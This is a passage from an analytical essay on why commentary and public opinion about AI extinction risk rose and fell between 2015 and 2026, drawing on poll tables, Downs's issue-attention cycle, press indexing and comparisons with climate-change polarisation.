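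Politicians mostly responded to arguments others had already made. The White House began to take extinction seriously only after the Statement on AI Risk, and Donald Trump wrote his "hoax" post in response to Amodei's essay. Indexing better explains what happened next. Josh Hammer and other conservative columnists defended Trump's position within weeks of his post, and editorial boards took sides on SB 1047 in 2024 while California's legislature and governor were deciding whether to enact it. News coverage also influences politicians. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches about climate change in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that legislators adapt what they talk about to news stories and outside events.

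Replacement is the hardest explanation to test. It fits the long record fairly well, since Pinker and Gary Marcus have changed their views little, and the Guardian and Reason changed their verdicts between 2014 and 2025 with different reviewers. Replacement should produce a slow drift, but if many new people start writing at once, the average opinion in print can change in a week without anyone changing their mind. Many did in September 2026, when most of the columnists had written little about AI before. Conversion happens too, as it did with Day, Klein and Aaronson. To find out which matters more, somebody would have to follow a group of writers who covered AI before ChatGPT, including those who later stopped writing about it.

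### The quiet of 2024 and early 2025

The economist Anthony Downs offered an explanation for lulls of this kind in 1972, in an article about the environment. He thought public attention goes through an "issue-attention cycle", whose stages *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length:

1. Experts are alarmed about a problem, but the public hasn't noticed it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly.
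3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem remains in a "twilight realm" with occasional revivals of interest.

Much of Downs's account fits. Experts argued about superintelligence for years before the public alarm of 2023. When politicians turned to solutions, they found that SB 1047 threatened companies California depends on and that a slowdown might help China. By February 2025, J. D. Vance could dismiss worries about safety at an international summit. Downs also noticed that the institutions people create during an alarm usually outlive it. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, was still testing models when attention returned.

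Other parts of Downs's theory fit badly. He thought problems fade when they hurt a minority and leave most people comfortable. Extinction would hurt everyone, and as of 2024 a loss of control had not hurt anyone. He also thought problems fade when they lack exciting qualities or lose them. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to the theory, quotes his remark that a problem must be "dramatic and exciting to maintain public interest", because people consume news partly as entertainment. Extinction is dramatic, but until 2026 there was nothing to film. In that respect it resembled the riots in Downs's example, which people stopped worrying about when television stopped showing them.

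Downs's theory fits the later period worst. He held that attention mostly rises and falls independently of real conditions. AI kept improving while interest was low, and commentators had a new incident to discuss when they returned to the subject. The theory also doesn't predict when attention will change, because Downs allowed each stage to last any length of time. It can explain why interest fell after 2023, but it would have explained a fall in 2025 equally well.

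A simpler explanation for the drop in coverage is indexing, the tendency of the press to follow debate among politicians. The Senate hearings of 2023 did not lead to a law, and national politicians turned to the 2024 election, in which extinction was hardly an issue. Both explanations could be true, and the evidence can't show how much each contributed.

### Did the public move first?

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and human survival since at least 2015, but the wording has varied. Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated a question from April 2015 about whether AI "could eventually pose a threat" to the human race's existence. YouGov (2023) was blunter in April 2023, asking 20,810 people how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) repeated its question that November. MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov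 (2025) reports two from 2025.

| Date | Source | Very worried or concerned | Somewhat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Monmouth University Poll | 16% | 28% | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University Poll | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | MarketingProfs | Not given | Not given | 36% |
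| March 2025 | YouGov | Not given | Not given | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 38% | 35% | 73% |

Only figures from the same pollster are comparable. The apparent fall between January and April 2023 probably comes from YouGov's harsher wording and from the 13% of its respondents who chose neither side. The jump to 73% in 2026 is also partly due to wording, because Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Our World in Data notes that long runs of comparable opinion data on AI are rare.

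The public was worried well before most commentators were. In 2015, 44% were already worried, and the Monmouth University Poll published that result with a computer scientist's reminder of the "huge gap" between machines and human-level intelligence. The figure had risen to 55% by January 2023, two months before the pause letter. ChatGPT was out by then and may explain some of the rise. But Palmer (2019) reported an April 2019 poll in which 57% of registered voters called AI a threat to the human race. Because the wording was different, this is only weak evidence that much of the rise came before ChatGPT.

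News coverage doesn't seem to have produced this worry directly. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. The letters of 2023 didn't raise national concern for long, if at all. Concern was slightly lower in November than in April, and lower again a year later.

It is harder to show that the public's worry put pressure on anyone. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. A newspaper editor who knew every number in the table could still have concluded that there was no demand for columns about superintelligence.

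By 2026 there was a better case that public pressure had moved elite opinion. Between December 2024 and June 2025, more than a year before Coxon resigned, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% to 47%, according to YouGov, and concern about extinction also rose. In September 2026, 53% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. So the public was already discontented when the warnings came. That may explain why politicians responded so quickly, and perhaps why Trump softened within two weeks of a Politico poll showing widespread fear, but it can't explain why the argument broke out that week.

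The public and the industry's critics came to hold similar views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which was also Amodei's position. The poll appeared about a week after his essay, too late to show who had influenced whom.

### The comparison with climate change

Political scientists have studied in detail how Americans came to disagree about climate change, the issue Trump likened AI to. Thirty years ago, Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about it. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tried to explain why Republicans became so much more sceptical. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage, and also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans. They concluded that when prominent Democrats spoke up for climate science, Republican voters took it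 as a sign that the issue belonged to the Democrats and became more doubtful.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found something similar. Conservatives who followed the news were more sceptical of climate change, which suggests that they had learned their scepticism from politicians and commentators. Their doubts about evolution were unrelated to how much news they followed. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) gives the usual reason that voters rely on such signals, which is that the science is too hard for most of them to judge.

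AI has the same features: the argument is technical, the remedies would cost a powerful industry a lot of money, and the issue initially belonged to neither party. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov poll in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Three years later, a clear gap had opened between the parties. YouGov found that 45% of independents called AI's risks very serious, which put them closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

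In YouGov's polls, the gap opened because liberals' concern rose while conservatives' held steady. Merkley and Stecula's account of climate opinion would suggest a different pattern, with Republicans becoming less worried as Democrats sounded the alarm. The same mechanism may have worked with the parties reversed. From early 2025, the politicians most vocal about AI were Vance, David Sacks and Trump, who promoted the industry and mocked "doomers". Liberals may have become more worried partly in reaction to them. Nobody has tested this, and liberals could also have been responding to the technology or to the companies' ties to Trump.

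Kamala Harris, Barack Obama and other leading Democrats took up the warnings in September 2026. The climate studies suggest that if Republican voters react as they did when Al Gore and other Democrats warned about climate change, conservative concern about AI should fall in polls over the next year or two. If it holds steady, that would be evidence that AI differs from climate change in this respect.

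There are already reasons to expect the politics of AI risk to differ from those of climate change. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on the danger of their product, while the heads of several AI companies have insisted on the danger of theirs. Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon give conservatives a way to fear AI without agreeing with Democrats. Climate scientists also have temperature records and a broad consensus, whereas AI researchers disagree about how large the danger is, so a Republican who doubts that AI will kill everyone can still agree with many experts.

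### Publicity and money

Many sceptics would explain the dates more simply, by saying that opinion follows publicity and funding and has little to do with evidence. Two of the events support this view. GPT-3 gave specialists much new evidence, but nobody organised a campaign around it and commentators hardly reacted. The Statement on AI Risk contained no new evidence, but it made headlines around the world after an advocacy group collected famous signatures for it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also showed that a few headlines can make people think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe.

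Money can influence coverage less directly. Open Philanthropy paid for AI fellows in congressional offices, and an office with a specialist in catastrophic risk is probably more likely to want a hearing on it. If Bennett is right, reporters then feel free to treat the subject seriously once there has been a hearing. None of these people has to be dishonest, or even know where the money came from.

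The sceptics' account doesn't easily explain the quiet of 2024, since the network of fellows that Politico described was already in place by October 2023. Investors and companies that wanted fewer rules also funded the other side. To show that funding drives opinion, someone would need to compare grants and advertising with coverage month by month, and include the campaigns that failed.

Publicity and evidence are also hard to separate when the news is that an expert is worried. A reader who can't judge the technical argument learns something from Hinton's signature, as a patient does from a second doctor's opinion. The signature is weaker evidence if Hinton is relying on the same thought experiments as everyone else, or if the organisers approached only people likely to agree.

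Publicity seems to influence what commentators write about more than what they conclude. The 2023 statement soon drew hostile articles in the Atlantic and Nature, and much of the attention to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025 was also hostile.
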